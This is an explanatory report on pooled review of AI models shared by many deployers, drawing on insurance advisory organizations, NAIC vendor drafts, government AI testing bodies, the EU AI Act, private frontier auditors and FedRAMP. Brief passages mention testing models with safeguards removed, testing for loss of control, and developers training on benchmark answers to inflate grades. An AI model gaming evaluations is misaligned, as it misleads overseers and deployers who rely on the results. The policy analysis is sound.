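# Central Review of AI Models Shared by Many Deployers: Lessons from Insurance Advisory Organizations

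## Shared models and the problem of reviewing them

In central review of an AI model, one body evaluates the model and many of its users rely on the result. For example, suppose twenty American insurers license the same home-insurance pricing model from one vendor. The model takes in facts about a house and returns a number that each insurer uses to set premiums. Each insurer must be able to show that the model is accurate for its own customers and that using it breaks no state law, including the laws against unfair discrimination. If each insurer sells policies in ten states, the model can appear in two hundred filings, the documents that insurers give state regulators to support their prices. Much of what those filings must establish about the model will be identical.

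State regulators are now working out how much of this work they could do just once. In July 2026, their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), published a draft *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*. It covers outside data and models for pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure, and on what terms) in property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car policies. Under the draft, the regulator can ask for a vendor's model either in the insurer's own filing or in a separate filing made directly by the vendor. A separate filing could spare the twenty insurers a good deal of repetition, but not all of it. Some states have the power to evaluate only an insurer's rates, so regulators there would treat the vendor's filing as part of the insurer's and would still expect the insurer to show that the model produces sound rates.

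The same arrangement is common in the AI industry, and the following terms apply to both industries. An *upstream provider*, such as the vendor in the example, develops a model and supplies it to others. A *deployer*, such as any of the twenty insurers, uses a supplied model in its own product or decisions. A *shared model* is a single model that one upstream provider supplies to many deployers. A *pooled review* is a single evaluation of a shared model whose result several deployers or regulators use, and the *central reviewer* is the body that conducts it. *Local validation* is a deployer's own test of the model on its own data, users and task.

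A *foundation model* is a large AI model that its developer trains for general use and on which other companies build many different products, such as a customer-service assistant or a tool that summarizes medical notes. Insurance vendors mostly sell much narrower models. The NAIC draft defines a pricing model as one that relates losses, expenses and risk factors to one another to develop rates. A pricing model's reviewer therefore knows what the model is for and can eventually compare its predictions with actual claims. A foundation model's reviewer cannot do the same for all of its uses at once, because the medical deployer and the customer-service deployer would count different things as failure.

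### What a review can examine

"Reviewing the model" can mean examining the model itself, the provider's governance, or the deployer's use of the model. *Auditing large language models* (2023) makes this distinction for the text-generating foundation models behind chatbots and proposes auditing the three separately.

Governance is the easiest of these to review once for everybody, because the findings do not depend on the deployer. The auditor checks whether the provider's quality controls are adequate, documents how the provider developed the model, and identifies who in the company is responsible for which failures. The findings go out of date, so the NAIC draft would have vendors update their governance documents every year and report material changes to a model as they happen. A governance review is also rather indirect evidence of how a model behaves, since a company with excellent procedures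 can still release a model that treats some groups worse than others. For harms such as discrimination and misinformation, *Auditing large language models* relies mainly on the other two audits.

A single review of the model can meet part of every deployer's needs. Some properties, such as what the training data contain or how easily an attacker can extract personal information from the model, are the same for every customer, so a central reviewer can establish them once for each version. Accuracy is harder to review centrally because it depends on the task. The paper suggests testing the model on many possible downstream uses and combining the results in a weighted score. That is workable, but whoever sets the weights decides whose uses count most, and a deployer with an unusual use may learn little from the total. The paper's example is TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions across 38 subject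 areas that yields a percentage score for truthfulness. A high score does not establish that the model will be truthful in any particular specialty. A hospital could therefore take a high score as a reason to test the model further, but hardly as a substitute for that testing.

Deployers often modify foundation models, which further complicates central review. Once a deployer has retrained a model on its own data, the central reviewer's findings describe a slightly different system from the one in service, and somebody has to test how far those findings still hold.

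A single review of a shared model cannot cover how every deployer uses it. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada insurance regulator, gave an example at a February 2026 meeting (minutes in NAIC, *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group*, 2026). A vendor had supplied records of driving violations from the motor vehicle departments of Nevada and other states. The states' laws on violations differ, and insurers used the records without understanding which violations they could charge for under Nevada law. The problem lay in how the insurers used the records in Nevada, so it could have arisen even if every record was correct, and a reviewer who looked only at the vendor's product would have had no reason to find it.

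The NAIC draft divides the work in much the same way. The vendor documents its governance and the model's purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations and performance. Insurers remain responsible for judging whether the model suits their own business, validating and monitoring it, and complying with the law. Under this division, our twenty insurers could share much of the paperwork, but each would still have to provide its regulator with a local validation.

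### Who could do the reviewing

*Auditing large language models* leaves open who should carry out the audits. The realistic candidates are the provider, each deployer, a private body that deployers support jointly, and a public authority. In practice, they differ mostly in how much access they have. The paper borrows a scale of access from Koshiyama and colleagues. An auditor at the bottom has only public information about how the developer made the system. An auditor in the middle can work with the model and alter its parameters. A proper governance audit needs the top level, where the auditor has what the developer has, including the training data and the reasons behind design choices.

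The provider is already in place to review the model. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, and its managers can ignore an internal finding that threatens sales, so the paper insists on outside auditors. The provider also usually doesn't know how its customers will use the model.

Deployers hold the customer records and see the complaints, but they see only as much of the model as their contract allows. Companies that build on a foundation model often reach it only through an application programming interface (API), which returns answers to their requests without showing how the model works. The NAIC draft makes insurers responsible for securing contractual access to the information they need. That is a reasonable demand to make of a national insurer with lawyers and a large account, but a small insurer negotiating with the same vendor may have to accept the standard terms.

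A pooled private body could bargain for all of them and combine their experience. Insurance already has bodies that combine experience, called *advisory organizations*. They are licensed by states, and they prepare loss estimates, rating rules, policy forms or models for many insurers and file them with regulators. *Ultimate Effects of McCarran-Ferguson Federal Antitrust Exemption on Insurer Activity are Unclear* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how they work. At the time, the largest one in property and casualty insurance, the Insurance Services Office, drew its data from insurers with about 35% of the market in personal lines and 60 to 65% in commercial lines. Few insurers could have collected such broad data on actual losses on their own.

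An advisory organization, however, produces the estimates it files, so it has a developer's access to them. The state reviews them, which means the organization is not strictly a central reviewer. An AI industry body testing another company's model would start in a weaker position, because it would have only its members' experience and whatever access the provider agreed to give.

Public authorities can compel disclosure, though somewhat indirectly. State insurance departments license insurers but do not ordinarily license the software companies that supply them. At the February meeting, LaCosta Wix of AHIP, a health insurers' trade association, questioned whether states had any authority over vendors. The NAIC draft mostly works around this problem. Vendors would register voluntarily and promise to answer regulators' questions within set times. If a vendor withheld information about a model,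 the regulator could forbid insurers in the state from using that model.

The threat's effectiveness must depend on how much the vendor needs insurance customers. Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, another trade group, warned in the same NAIC discussion that vendors not focused exclusively on US insurers might be unwilling or unable to comply with the earlier, stricter version of the framework. Abbott was arguing against regulation on behalf of an industry that would bear some of its costs, but the concern is reasonable, because a foundation model developer with dozens of other markets could leave the insurance market rather than comply.

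### Why insurance is a useful precedent

Insurance has faced the problem of shared models for decades, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Each state regulates insurance separately, so a company that sells in many states answers to many regulators. Insurers must also be ready to justify their rates, although how much they have to prove in advance varies. When GAO compared five states in 2005, California required prior approval for many rates, while Illinois left most of them to the market. Finally, few insurers have enough data of their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025), the industry has more than 1,000 property and casualty companies, but the 25 largest groups wrote 71% of the $852.9 billion in premiums in 2023. That averages about $24 billion for each large group and roughly a quarter of a billion for each of the rest.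 A smaller company may see too few claims in a line of business to estimate next year's losses confidently, or to check a vendor's model that estimates them. GAO found that single insurers were unlikely to have sufficient data or expertise in every line they sold, and that they relied on advisory organizations for a significant part of ratemaking. In February 2026, Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, expressed hope that small companies would similarly be able to rely on outside AI models.

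State insurance regulators try to act together through the NAIC, which dates from 1871. The chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five US territories govern it. The NAIC writes model laws, which have no legal effect until a state enacts them, and it has no regulatory power of its own. Kevin McCarty, then its president, described it as a forum for standard setting and wrote that "it is not a regulator" in a letter reported by PropertyCasualty360 (2012).

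That limitation shows in the recent drafts. A version from December 2025 would have required vendors to register before insurers could use their models, and to register, a vendor would have needed a favorable assessment of its governance. The draft left the assessor unspecified, suggesting in parentheses a state, a lead regulator, a committee of regulators, or "other". Many of the twenty-three interested parties who commented opposed compulsory registration. By July 2026 registration had become voluntary, and an annual attestation by a senior leader at the vendor that the governance program was effective had replaced the assessment. The registry that the NAIC proposes to host would therefore pool the vendors' documents, but each state would still have to judge them for itself. This was still a proposal in August, when the working group heard from those who had commented on it, according to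 the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

### Four tests for a pooled review

Pooled review is attractive because it saves effort, but that is little use if the review is bad. The first test is therefore *review quality*, which is whether a central reviewer finds the faults that matter to the people who rely on it. Better access and more data should help the reviewer find these faults, but distance from the deployer's actual use will make them harder to find, as the Nevada records suggest.

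*Concentration risk* is the danger that one supplier's or reviewer's failure harms many deployers at once. If twenty insurers each examine a model badly, they will probably make somewhat different mistakes, and one may notice what the others missed. If all twenty rely on a single reviewer, they all inherit its mistakes. This is an old worry in insurance. GAO listed inaccurate pricing as a possible result of letting one organization dominate loss forecasting.

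Antitrust law also makes it awkward for the twenty insurers to discuss the model together, because they are competitors and the model helps set their premiums. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 partially exempts insurance from federal antitrust law. Legal experts told GAO that without this exemption, jointly projecting future losses might be illegal. AI deployers in most other industries have no such exemption.

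The remaining test is *accountability*, or who is responsible when a model that passed its review causes harm. The NAIC draft keeps insurers fully responsible for complying with the law. It also asks a senior leader at the vendor to attest that the model complies with the insurance laws of every state where insurers use it for pricing or underwriting. A homeowner overcharged because of the model could then say that both the insurer and the vendor had vouched for it, and under central review, that the reviewer had too.

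## How insurance advisory organizations file shared models

An advisory organization's basic product is the *prospective loss cost*, which is the expected future cost of claims per unit insured, before adding the insurer's expenses and profit. In home insurance, the unit might be one house covered for one year. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) produces loss costs for each state, for territories within it and for classes of customer. Thompson, a senior vice president of ISO, explained how it does this to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Mr. Kevin Thompson* (2006). He was defending the industry's antitrust exemption, so the testimony is better evidence of ISO's procedure than of the procedure's benefits.

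### From past claims to a loss cost

Insurers send ISO statistics on their policies and losses. ISO combines these statistics without showing any insurer another's data. The combined figures describe the past, but insurers need an estimate for policies they have not yet sold.

Suppose insurers in one state report 100,000 house-years of coverage and $16.8 million in claims, or $168 per house. Some of those claims are still open and will cost more than the insurers have recorded. Actuaries estimate the final total from how much earlier years' claims grew after the same point, a step called *loss development*. If those claims grew by 8%, the $168 becomes about $181. Actuaries then adjust the figure for expected changes in costs by the time the new policies are in force, a step called *trend*. If costs rise by 5% a year for two years, the prospective loss cost is about $200 per house.

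The choice of trend matters a good deal, since the same data would give about $192 at 3% a year instead of 5%. Thompson stressed that ISO's actuaries do more than apply an inflation forecast to last year's losses. They look separately at how often people claim and how large the claims are, and they allow for deductibles, policy limits, one-off events and changes in how readily people sue.

Even pooled data can be sparse. Commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims by other people, has more than 1,100 classes, from hardware stores to coal mines. ISO generally combines several years of data from all states to estimate how the classes differ.

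This work is expensive, but many companies share the cost. ISO spent more than $11 million in 2005 on its loss costs, rules and forms for general liability alone. A typical insurer with $50 million of premiums in that line, spread over 25 states, paid about $75,000 for them. Roughly 150 customers of that size would cover ISO's costs. An insurer working alone could hardly do the work for $75,000, even though it would not have to reproduce everything that ISO does.

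### Filing the loss cost

Iowa's statute, for example, sets out separate duties for the advisory organization and the insurer. Under section 515F.12 of the Iowa Code, *Advisory organizations* (2026), an advisory organization must file all its prospective loss costs with the state insurance commissioner for approval. It must also file the supplementary rating information, which is broadly the rules for applying the loss costs, and every later change to either.

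Section 515F.5, which the legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces, sets the filing rules for insurers. With narrow exceptions, an insurer must file every manual, class rate, rating plan and rating rule that it proposes to use. It can refer to supporting material that the commissioner has already approved instead of supplying it again. This *adoption by reference* allows one loss cost filing to serve many insurers.

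Both kinds of filing normally go through the System for Electronic Rates and Forms Filing (SERFF), which the NAIC runs for the states. The filer uploads its documents, the state's analysts send written questions, and the filer answers them in the same system. Although the states share SERFF, each conducts its own review.

For the $200 loss cost, an analyst might ask why ISO chose a trend of 5%, or whether the data include an unusually bad storm year. In Iowa, the commissioner can demand any supporting information missing from a filing, and the waiting period begins only when the filer provides it. If the information doesn't arrive within a reasonable time, the commissioner can return the filing, which then counts as never filed.

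Once the filing is complete, it must wait thirty days before taking effect, and the commissioner can extend the wait by up to fifteen days by giving written notice. If the commissioner does not disapprove the filing in that time, it counts as meeting the law's requirements. An insurer therefore can't tell from a loss cost's legal status how closely anybody examined it, because the commissioner may simply have let the period run out.

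Iowa's waiting period makes its system a form of *prior approval*, in which a rate has to pass the regulator's review before an insurer can charge it. In a *file-and-use* state, an insurer can charge a new rate as soon as it files, and the regulator can object later. File-and-use is quicker, which helps an insurer whose costs are rising. But if the analyst finds a mistake by asking about the storm year, customers in a file-and-use state may already have paid a rate based on it.

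States also examine ISO as an organization, and they share this work more directly. One state typically conducts the examination and makes its report available to all the others. At the time of the testimony, New York was conducting an examination and Georgia had recently conducted one. These examinations cover ISO's operations and supplement the review of particular loss costs.

### How each insurer sets its own rate

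The $200 covers only claims. ISO stopped developing complete rates in 1989, and insurers can accept, adjust or ignore its loss costs. An insurer that adopts one turns it into a rate with a *loss cost multiplier*:

loss cost multiplier = modification / (1 − expense share − profit share)

rate = prospective loss cost × loss cost multiplier

The *modification* is the insurer's adjustment for how its own customers differ from the average. A modification of 1.00 means the insurer expects average losses, and 0.90 means it expects losses 10% below average. The expense and profit shares are fractions of the final premium, so the formula divides by the fraction left for claims. If expenses and profit take 35% of each premium, the other 65% has to pay the claims.

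Here are two insurers that adopt the same loss cost:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Who must justify it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Prospective loss cost | $200 | $200 | Advisory organization |
| Modification | 1.00 | 0.90 | Each insurer |
| Expense share | 30% | 25% | Each insurer |
| Profit share | 5% | 5% | Each insurer |
| Loss cost multiplier | 1.538 | 1.286 | Each insurer |
| Rate | about $308 | about $257 | Each insurer |

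The state reviews the $200 once, however many insurers adopt it. The entries below it in the table are specific to each insurer and account for the whole $51 difference between the two rates. Without its modification, B would charge about $286, so its lower expenses explain about $22 of the difference. The other $29 or so comes from its claim that its customers are 10% cheaper to insure.

That claim needs evidence, and a small insurer may not have enough. Suppose one house in twenty has a claim each year. An insurer with 2,000 houses would expect 100 claims, but chance alone would typically move the number by about ten in either direction, so one good year would be weak evidence that its customers were 10% better than average. An insurer with 200,000 houses would expect 10,000 claims, and chance would typically move that number by only about 1%, so it could make the case much more convincingly.

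To address this problem, Iowa's statute lets the commissioner require an insurer to base its rates on its own loss and expense information. If the insurer's loss information is not *actuarially credible* (roughly, there is too little of it to be reliable), the insurer can supplement it with information that an advisory organization has filed. The commissioner can also ask an insurer to explain why it uses the organization's information and how it combines that information with its own. An insurer that adopts the organization's filing by reference doesn't have to justify the $200 again, but the commissioner can still ask whether $200 is a sensible starting point for that insurer.

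With limited exceptions, the insurer can then issue policies in Iowa only on the terms it has filed. If B later wants to change its modification to 0.95, it must file the change, even though the shared loss cost has stayed the same.

### From loss tables to predictive models

A loss table assigns the same loss cost to every house in a given territory and class. In June 2011, PropertyCasualty360 reported that ISO had begun filing an optional rating rule based on a set of predictive models called ISO Risk Analyzer Homeowners. Its environmental module predicts losses for much smaller areas than the traditional territories. It makes separate predictions for causes of loss such as wind, fire, hail, theft and water damage, and can add them into a single figure.

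For example, two houses in the same territory might each have a loss cost of $200 in the table. If the module predicts $90 of hail losses for the first and $30 for the second, with $140 of other losses for each, their loss costs would become $230 and $170. The average is still $200, but the owner of the first house now pays a higher premium and may want to know why.

The filing route stayed much the same. ISO filed the rule with state regulators, planning to complete the process for several states at a time, and insurers could choose whether to use it. But the reviewer's job became harder. An analyst can largely check a table by repeating the arithmetic on the claims from that territory. A small area may have had hardly any hail claims, so a model's prediction for it depends on patterns the developers found elsewhere. The analyst has to ask which facts about a location go into the model,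 why the developers chose them, and how well the model predicts claims they did not use to build it. Fine geographic detail can also stand in for race or income, which raises questions of unfair discrimination that the average for a large territory might not.

Predictive models also strengthen the case for regulators to share their reviews. A loss cost for Iowa estimates claims in Iowa, so Ohio's regulator would learn little from checking it. But a model built from many states' data can be filed in both states in nearly the same form. If regulators each review it from scratch, they will ask many of the same questions about its design.

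Each insurer still has to check how the model fits its own business, because an old adjustment may no longer be right. Suppose insurer B's customers cost 10% less than average to insure because they lived in the parts of each territory with the least hail. Under the loss table, a modification of 0.90 was right. The new model already accounts for their location and gives them an average loss cost of $180. If B keeps its 0.90 modification, it counts their location twice and charges about $231 when it needs about $257. As with the Nevada driving records, the error would be in how the insurer used the product.

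### Vendors that are not advisory organizations

Many of the companies that now sell pricing models did not begin as advisory organizations, and the rules for them vary by state. *Big Data, AI and the Rate-Making Revolution Can Mean Intellectual Property Trouble* (Tosaris, 2024) compares California and Massachusetts. California allows advisory organizations to prepare policy forms and manuals, including prospective loss costs, but they do not make rates or file rating plans. Massachusetts licenses "rating organizations", which can also file rates and rating plans. A vendor selling the same product in both states might therefore be able to file a complete rating plan in Massachusetts but only some of its components in California.

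A vendor with neither status may be able to file its model directly if the state accepts such filings. Its customers can then refer to that filing, much as they would to ISO's. In other states, an insurer submits the model to the regulator as part of its rate filing. The vendor either gives its technical documents to each customer or arranges to send them separately to the regulator to support the customer's filing.

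Vendors care about the difference because the documents may contain trade secrets. According to Tosaris, they are generally willing to show sensitive material to a regulator, but a filing can become public. California opens rating organizations' filings to public inspection, and its insurance department has historically held that everything in a rate application should be available. Massachusetts treats all filings as public once it has decided on them. Its statute disclaims any intention to discourage reasonable competition, but in 2006 its commissioner refused to strike a report containing confidential rating information from the record of a rate case, reasoning that anyone who might challenge the rates had to be able to evaluate the data and methods behind them.

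The homeowner with the $230 loss cost cannot seriously challenge it without knowing how the model works, but a competitor could use the same information to copy the model, which would discourage vendors from investing in one. For central review, this means a vendor may be willing to file in one state but reluctant in another, even if the regulators want the same documents.

### The NAIC's proposals for vendors

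The NAIC has been trying to make this process more orderly. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft of its *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), according to minutes in NAIC (2025). The draft covered underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection and medical necessity reviews as well as pricing.

The draft's compulsory registration would have had three stages: "applied", "applied with governance approval" and "registered". None of them would have meant that a particular model was approved. Each state could approve models through a separate filing process, which it could use at its discretion. A state might require a filing because a model had a large effect on consumers, used new or opaque methods, or had attracted complaints. The vendor would describe the model's purpose, method, inputs, outputs,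 test results and version history. The state could then approve the model, allow it on conditions or disapprove it.

This second process was fairly close to Iowa's process for loss costs. The organization that made the model would submit it, the state would decide on it, and insurers would use the result. But life insurers objected in ACLI's *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* that the compulsory scheme had no statutory basis. In March 2026 the working group reached a consensus on a registry focused on governance, starting with pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's meeting summary.

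The July 2026 draft is therefore narrower, although Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Report*, describe it as the first phase of a broader project. Its voluntary, multistate registry would hold governance documents and list the insurers that had bought each vendor's data or models. An Iowa analyst who found a serious fault in a model while reviewing one insurer's rates could then look up which other insurers in the state had bought from the same vendor.

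The registry would also show how each state classifies the vendor, for example as an advisory organization or as a data and model vendor. States could still classify the vendor differently, and the draft does not change their filing requirements. The twenty insurers that share a home-insurance model in ten states would still make two hundred rate filings. If all ten states asked the vendor to file separately, the vendor could document the model in ten filings that the insurers could refer to. If none did, all two hundred rate filings might have to include the same documentation.

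The July draft has no equivalent of the December list of decisions, so registration would not mean that any state had approved a vendor's model. Regulators could still ask a registered vendor for test results, records of changes and other technical information.

Under the NAIC proposal, a vendor could mark information as confidential, and the NAIC would share it only with states that had the legal authority to keep it confidential. A state with broad public-records laws could therefore see less of the registry than other states unless it changed those laws. Vendors may also question whether the NAIC would keep their secrets safe. Baysinger and colleagues report that in mid-June 2026 an intruder gained access to NAIC systems containing data from credit rating companies, and that some of those companies stopped sending their data until the NAIC had dealt with the problem.

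A central record is useful only if it describes the model that insurers are using. Both drafts therefore call for notice of material changes to data or models, including the retirement of a model. Under the December draft, vendors would notify regulators. Under the July draft, they would submit the changes to the registry, and regulators could request documents if a change seemed to significantly alter the model's behavior, risks or effect on consumers. Iowa places a heavier duty on advisory organizations, which must file every change to their loss costs for approval.

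The July draft does not define "material," and what vendors must report depends heavily on that definition. An update could leave the average predicted loss at $200 but raise the prediction for older houses by 15% and lower it slightly for all the others. A vendor that looked only at the average would see no change worth reporting, but the change would matter to the owners of older houses. A change to the data can have a similar effect even if the model's formula stays the same, so it makes sense that the notice requirement covers changes to either one.

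The working group received eleven comment letters on the July draft, and recurring requests included a clearer definition of material change, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). The drafters planned to consider revisions and hoped to have a version ready for possible adoption at the fall meeting, where the working group's session was scheduled for November 16, 2026. The NAIC page for the group lists the session but gives no result, so it is unclear whether the group adopted the framework, changed it or put off the decision. Adoption would still leave much for the states to do, because the July draft only encourages them to protect vendors' filings as they do insurers' filings, and some would need new legislation first.

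## How foundation models are evaluated for many users today

An Iowa insurer that adopts an approved loss cost can rely on an earlier review in place of part of its own work. Several bodies now test foundation models, and some can examine a model more directly than an analyst reading a rate filing. But their results do not legally replace part of a deployer's own work in the same way. If a regulator or a court asks why a hospital thought a tool for summarizing medical notes was fit for use, the hospital can offer a published evaluation as one piece of evidence but will have to supply the rest.

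### Government testing bodies

In the United States, a small center in the Commerce Department tests foundation models before and after release. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the fall of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Taxpayers fund it, and developers take part voluntarily. In May 2026, its parent institute, NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*). By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

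Developers frequently give the center versions of a model with some or all safeguards removed. Testers can then measure abilities that refusals would largely hide, such as how much the model could help with a cyberattack. The agreements allow them to do this testing on classified systems.

The center uses this access mainly to study national security, so even the full results would answer only some of a deployer's questions. Deployers now see very little of those results. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the center has stopped publishing its research, and Congress started asking why in August. The center also has no permanent leader. Two former officials said that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could mute the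 center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than ISO spent in 2005 on general liability insurance alone.

Another federal process is even less transparent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 has national security agencies measure models' cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides a model meets the threshold, the government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access. After that, the developer can release the model to "trusted partners", a group meant to include critical infrastructure firms. These partners are deployers and would have good reason to want the results.

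The federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models instead, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The White House has disclosed just as little about the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August 2026. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not released the document, the metrics or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). Until the government publishes the criteria, deployers can't tell what standards a model has met.

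A newer NIST program, the AI Technology Evaluation, may be more useful to ordinary deployers. It will grade models' performance in select areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers who haven't seen the test questions can't train a model on the answers to inflate its grade. But deployers whose work falls outside the selected areas will still have to find their own evidence.

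The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, operates on much the same basis, with public funding and access that developers provide by agreement. It publishes research and free testing software. In late 2024 the institute and its US counterpart also published joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and cautioned readers not to treat the results as a finding that a model was safe or unsafe. The institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a release, and relying on its tests does not reduce a British deployer's legal duties.

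### What EU law requires of model providers

The European Union has gone further by writing duties for upstream providers into law. Article 53 of its 2024 AI Act requires providers of foundation models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models", to prepare two sets of documents. The first, which regulators can ask to see, covers how the provider trained and tested the model and includes the test results. The second is for companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties under the Act. Most open-source models are exempt from both requirements.

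The two sets have different minimum contents. Annex XII of the Act lists what a downstream company must receive, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration, and information about the training data. Test results are not on the list. A company building the medical-notes tool would therefore learn how long a document the model can accept. But a provider that had measured how often the model gets a drug dose wrong could argue that it did not have to share the figure. The company could reply that nobody can understand a model's limitations without such figures, and the Act's general wording gives that argument some support.

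Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their providers must evaluate them, including by simulated attack, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Providers pay for this work. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them and can itself evaluate a model if it cannot tell from the documents whether the provider has complied.

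A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds detail. A provider that signs it agrees to answer downstream companies' requests for further information, normally within fourteen days, and to have qualified outsiders evaluate its systemic-risk models. The provider can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. Signatories publish summaries of their safety documents where needed and give the AI Office the full versions. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

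Following the Code helps a provider show that it has met its own obligations. The downstream company gets documents, but no presumption that its product complies. The Act sets separate duties for deployers and for firms that modify a model.

### Private auditors

Private evaluators also test foundation models, usually by arrangement with the developer, and some work under contract. METR, a nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

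Deployers often can't tell how free an evaluator was to report what it found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Developers that offer more access typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A favorable report may therefore be accurate but omit a test that went badly.

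Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the paper. The paper proposes regular audits of companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would check the companies' safety and security claims, with access to the model's internals, training processes, governance records and staff. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors would rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they equate with the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

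The audits would cover unreliable behavior as well as misuse and theft, so deployers could learn something useful from them. But their main subject is the company, which makes them more like the examinations of ISO that one state conducts and shares with the others than like the review of a particular loss cost. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would see the full reports. Outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version, and a deployer would usually see only the summary.

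An auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for alternative ways to pay auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also call for a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. They propose safe harbors for good-faith auditing and safety research, but these would not protect a deployer that relied on an audit.

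The industry has since accepted part of this idea voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a White House accord under which an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether each company's controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding, but a deployer would want a stronger commitment in a contract.

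Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed to make outside testing compulsory. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that, under the proposal, government agencies or private organizations they license would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a model's release, or even its developer's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton does not say who would pay the testers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for evaluators embedded in the companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee.

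Licensed private testers would serve a different purpose from advisory organizations. Amodei's tests would establish whether a model is too dangerous to release, while an insurance regulator wants to know whether a model prices houses accurately and fairly. A safe model could still do this badly. Passing the tests also wouldn't protect anyone from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not shield AI companies from liability. If passing doesn't protect the developer, it is unlikely to protect a deployer.

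### Pooled reviews of cloud services and other suppliers

Organizations that rent computing power and software from cloud suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft faced a similar problem earlier. Each needs to know whether its supplier is secure, and most of the answer is the same for all of that supplier's customers.

The US government's solution, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), dates from 2011. In its traditional form, a supplier documents its security controls (more than 300 for a service of moderate sensitivity) and pays an accredited outside assessor to test them. A federal agency reviews the evidence and, if satisfied, authorizes the service for its own use. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence. The public sees a list of authorized services, but the detailed evidence generally goes only to agencies.

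Since December 2022, federal law has required agencies to presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for their own authorizations. A second agency therefore starts with the first one's evidence and can demand more only if it shows a need, though it remains responsible for its own security. This arrangement closely resembles adoption by reference in insurance.

FedRAMP's authorization process was slow and expensive, and a supplier often had to find an agency willing to sponsor it. In 2025 the program began a redesign, called 20x, that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and lets suppliers apply without a sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists points to FedRAMP as a precedent for AI because outsiders carry out the assessments and federal agencies make the final decision. FedRAMP already authorizes some AI services, but it reviews only their security,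 so an agency that buys an authorized chatbot still has to evaluate the quality of its answers.

European banks have audited their cloud suppliers together. Banking rules require them to secure the right to inspect suppliers of their critical functions, but a supplier with hundreds of bank customers does not want hundreds of inspections, and few banks have enough specialists to do one well. In 2017 Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, helped start the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, in which financial firms use their inspection rights jointly. Members agree on what to examine, contribute their own auditors and receive the findings, but they do not publish the reports. The group has audited Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and joint auditing now has a firm legal basis.

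The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing let a bank use its inspection rights through pooled audits, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, still allows this. The bank stays fully responsible for what it outsources. The guidelines also let a bank use certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides, but for critical functions the bank must judge whether these are sufficient and should not rely on them alone over time. This stricter treatment seems sensible because banks that run an audit themselves can make sure it covers the services they use, while a supplier has some reason to choose a scope it expects to pass.

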